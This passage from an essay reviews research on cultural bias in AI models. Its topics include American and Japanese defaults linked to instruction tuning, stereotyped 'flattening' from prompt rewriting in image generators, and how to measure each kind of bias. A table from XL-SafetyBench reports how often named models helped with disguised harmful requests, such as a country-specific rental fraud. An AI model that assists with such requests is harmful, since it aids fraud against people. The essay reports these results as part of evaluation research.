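The harm depends on what the sentence attributes to people. A wrong guess about someone's shoes is easy to correct, but a wrong guess that they are dishonest may lose them a job. One rough way to separate these kinds of assertion is to try to rewrite them so that they describe an occasion. "Chinese brides wear red" becomes "At traditional weddings in China, the bride usually wears red", which is more accurate and no longer describes Chinese women in general. "Chinese people are very reclusive", which resembles an entry in GenericsKB, can't be rewritten this way because it is a claim about character, and a knowledge base of customs doesn't need it.

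A filter based on tone would often make the wrong choice here. "Leaving a tip in Japan can cause offence" sounds negative but is useful to a tourist, while "Mexicans wear sombreros" sounds neutral but is a stereotype. A language model might do better, but *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and Bachmann, 2026) found that language models flag stereotypes too often and don't reliably take the cultural context into account. The study tested American, Dutch and Chinese contexts, and prompts in languages other than English seemed to help. A filter that uses a language model could therefore delete many harmless customs, particularly if it is prompted in English.

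Recording disagreement would keep more of the information. An entry could state what share of people follow a custom, who they are and on which occasions they follow it. A model could then write "many families" or ask the user. CultureBank's agreement levels are a step in this direction, but a model can't learn about the disagreement from an entry with a level of 0.5 if a program turns that entry into an unqualified sentence before training.

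Having models play down cultural differences would be the wrong way to correct these problems. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared estimates from four models with a survey of many societies. After a correction for sampling noise, the models' estimates varied between societies only about half as much as the survey answers did (47% to 54%). A model can therefore stereotype Mexicans and still underestimate how much everyday norms differ between Mexico and elsewhere.

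### Biases that missing facts don't explain

Some bias probably comes from missing knowledge. *WikiOriginQA* reports that models did better on questions from Wikipedia articles that were in English or had an English version. The paper acknowledges that the other questions may have been harder. But missing knowledge can't explain several other results.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what the emergency phone number is, without naming one. They used 44 questions in 12 languages. For each language other than English, they calculated

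B = P(the response includes the American answer) − P(the American answer is also right locally),

where the second term averages over the questions and the countries associated with the language. The subtraction matters because answers can coincide. The models included the American answer in 50% of their responses, and chance overlap would explain 26%, so B was 0.24 on average.

Many of these responses were more clumsy than wrong. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave the right local answer but added the American one, for example by listing +1 after South Korea's dialling code. In 6.5%, it gave only the American answer even though the local one was different. For example, it answered a question in French about when the constitution was signed with the date for the United States.

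Instruction tuning raised B in every model family that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. Tuned models tended to list more answers, and the United States was usually among them. They also tended to give more even representation to countries that share a language, which one wouldn't expect if tuning had erased their knowledge of the smaller countries. So the stronger American default seems to come from how the models learned to answer.

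Mor-Lan and colleagues give a further argument that I find harder to accept, namely

 that the American default isn't a fallback for missing knowledge because it persists in the best models. When the prompt named the country, the more accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes. But that share can rise while such mistakes become rarer, so the comparison before and after tuning is better evidence.

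Language models don't always favour the United States. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) put 1,320 open questions to eight models in each of 24 languages. The questions, such as which values shape family life, left the model to choose the place. Most often it chose a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States, and one named both equally often.

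To find out when this preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, in English only. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Tuning lowered this figure in seven of the eight pairs, for example from 0.79 to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B, and concentrated the answers on Japan and the United States. The developers of OLMo 2 7B also published an intermediate version, which shows that the figure fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after training on example answers and barely changed afterwards. Most of the tuned models named more countries in total than their pretrained versions did, so tuning hadn't erased their knowledge of other countries.

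A preference for Japan also doesn't mean that models know it especially well. In *WikiOriginQA*, GPT-5's answers didn't match the expected ones for 79 of 108 questions built from Japanese articles, and a manual check confirmed that most of these were errors.

Other studies broadly agree that later training matters. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces models' favouritism towards particular countries to post-training, and finds that the language of the prompt strengthens or weakens it. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) suggests that pretrained models already tend to differentiate between cultures and that instruction tuning strengthens this tendency. If this is right, developers who want a weaker cultural default should probably look at their example answers before adding more cultural facts.

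### When added knowledge produces a caricature

In image generators, cultural detail can itself cause bias. In some commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's request and adds detail before an image is generated, usually without the user seeing it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined this step in three systems from OpenAI and Google. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, has 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", each written without a country and then for 31 combinations of language and place.

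The rewritten requests for the United States stayed closest to those that named no country. Language may explain part of this, since the no-country requests were also in English, but it can't explain all of it. Requests about Germany, written in German, stayed closer to the no-country requests than English requests about Australia or India did.

Urman and colleagues also measured "flattening", the use of a few typical words for a place whatever the subject:

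flattening = ½ (prevalence + spread).

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of requests in which at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words appears. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. At least one of their ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of requests, so "snow", "alpine" or "chalet" could appear in a picture about almost anything. The additions also included pyramids for Egypt and sombreros for Mexico.

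To test whether the rewriting caused stereotyped pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten requests to two image generators that don't rewrite requests themselves. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia only with the rewritten requests. For India, the generators added some stereotyped details, such as the bindi, even with the original requests. The main test covered four English-speaking contexts and a smaller test covered Switzerland, so the causal evidence covers fewer contexts than the audit.

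Switzerland does have chalets, and a model without this knowledge couldn't have added them. The mistake was using it for every subject. A cultural knowledge base could easily have the same effect, especially one like CANDLE, which ranks assertions partly by how distinctive they are. If a system put the top Swiss entries into every prompt that mentions Switzerland, a story about a tax office in Zurich might well mention fondue.

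### Cultural awareness and safety

A model can also identify what offends people without being safe in other ways. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately in ten countries. One part uses disguised harmful requests, such as help with a rental fraud specific to South Korea, and counts how often the model assists. The other hides a cultural mistake in an ordinary task, and the model succeeds if it points out the mistake. For example, a user mentions throwing away bread as part of a larger plan, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

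| Model | Helped with harmful requests (%) | Noticed the cultural problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 11.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most cultural problems but assisted with harmful requests about fifteen times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the ten leading models in the study, those that detected more cultural problems tended to assist with harmful requests less often (a correlation of −0.74). Among the seven models with private parameters, the correlation was only −0.27, although seven models are too few to rule out a stronger link. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

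The cultural half also helps estimate how much missing knowledge matters. When the problematic act was the main subject of a short question, the models recognized the problem 83.2% of the time. When it was a detail in a larger task, they recognized it 49.9% of the time. Even if missing facts caused every failure on the short questions, and the same facts were missing in the larger tasks, they would explain only about a third of the failures on the larger tasks.

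### Who decides what is correct

Choi and colleagues had two native speakers per country choose the final scenarios, all of them university graduates who had lived there for at least 15 years. They are well qualified to spot an invented taboo, but two graduates can't represent how people in India differ by region, religion, class or age. The scoring makes this more serious. In the cultural half, a model earns points for pointing out a taboo, and there are no harmless scenarios where a warning would be a mistake, so a model that treated every Indian user as strictly traditional could score very well.

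*Whose Norms?* (2026) found that participants agreed with each other least when they judged scenarios from their own country, perhaps because they could think of more exceptions. If so, locals who disagree aren't necessarily judging carelessly, and agreement among outsiders is a poor sign that an assertion is accurate. The study also found that models could match the majority's choice without matching how divided people were. A test that accepts only the majority's answer can't detect this failure.

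Urman and colleagues argue that the people portrayed should help decide what a good picture of Finland or Egypt contains, and decline to define one themselves. This is fair, but people within a community also disagree, and somebody has to choose whom to ask. A knowledge base can at least record who supplied an entry and who objected to it, so that a developer in another country doesn't mistake one group's view for everyone's.

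### Which measure fits which kind of bias

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) distinguishes tests of facts about groups, values and associations, and argues that each kind needs its own interpretation and remedy. For the same reason, the three meanings of cultural bias need different tests.

| Meaning of bias | Suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regional gap | Accuracy on comparable questions about each region | The gap also shrinks if the model gets worse on the leading region |
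| Western default | Answers to prompts that name no country, compared with chance | The favoured country can change with the task |
| Stereotyped judgement | Questions about people where the text doesn't support the stereotype | A model that always declines to answer can look fair |

Accuracy on cultural questions is direct evidence only about the regional gap, and an overall gain doesn't show that the gap has narrowed. GD-COMET's overall accuracy rose, but its gap between the West and East Asia barely changed.

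Researchers should use more than one task to test which culture a model defaults to when it knows nothing about the user. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among 12 cultures without any information about the user. The United Kingdom and the United States together received about 35% of the choices, twice what they would have received if the choices had been spread equally. With open questions, Japan often came first.

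Stereotyped judgement needs its own test because it can get worse while accuracy improves, as happened when Gemini used web search. The test should also include questions where a difference between groups is real and relevant. Wang and colleagues give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men and not to women. They found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing such differences.

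A researcher can detect flattening only across many outputs. One picture of a Swiss family in a chalet is unremarkable, so the researcher also has to request pictures of Swiss offices, buses and elections, and count how many include a chalet.
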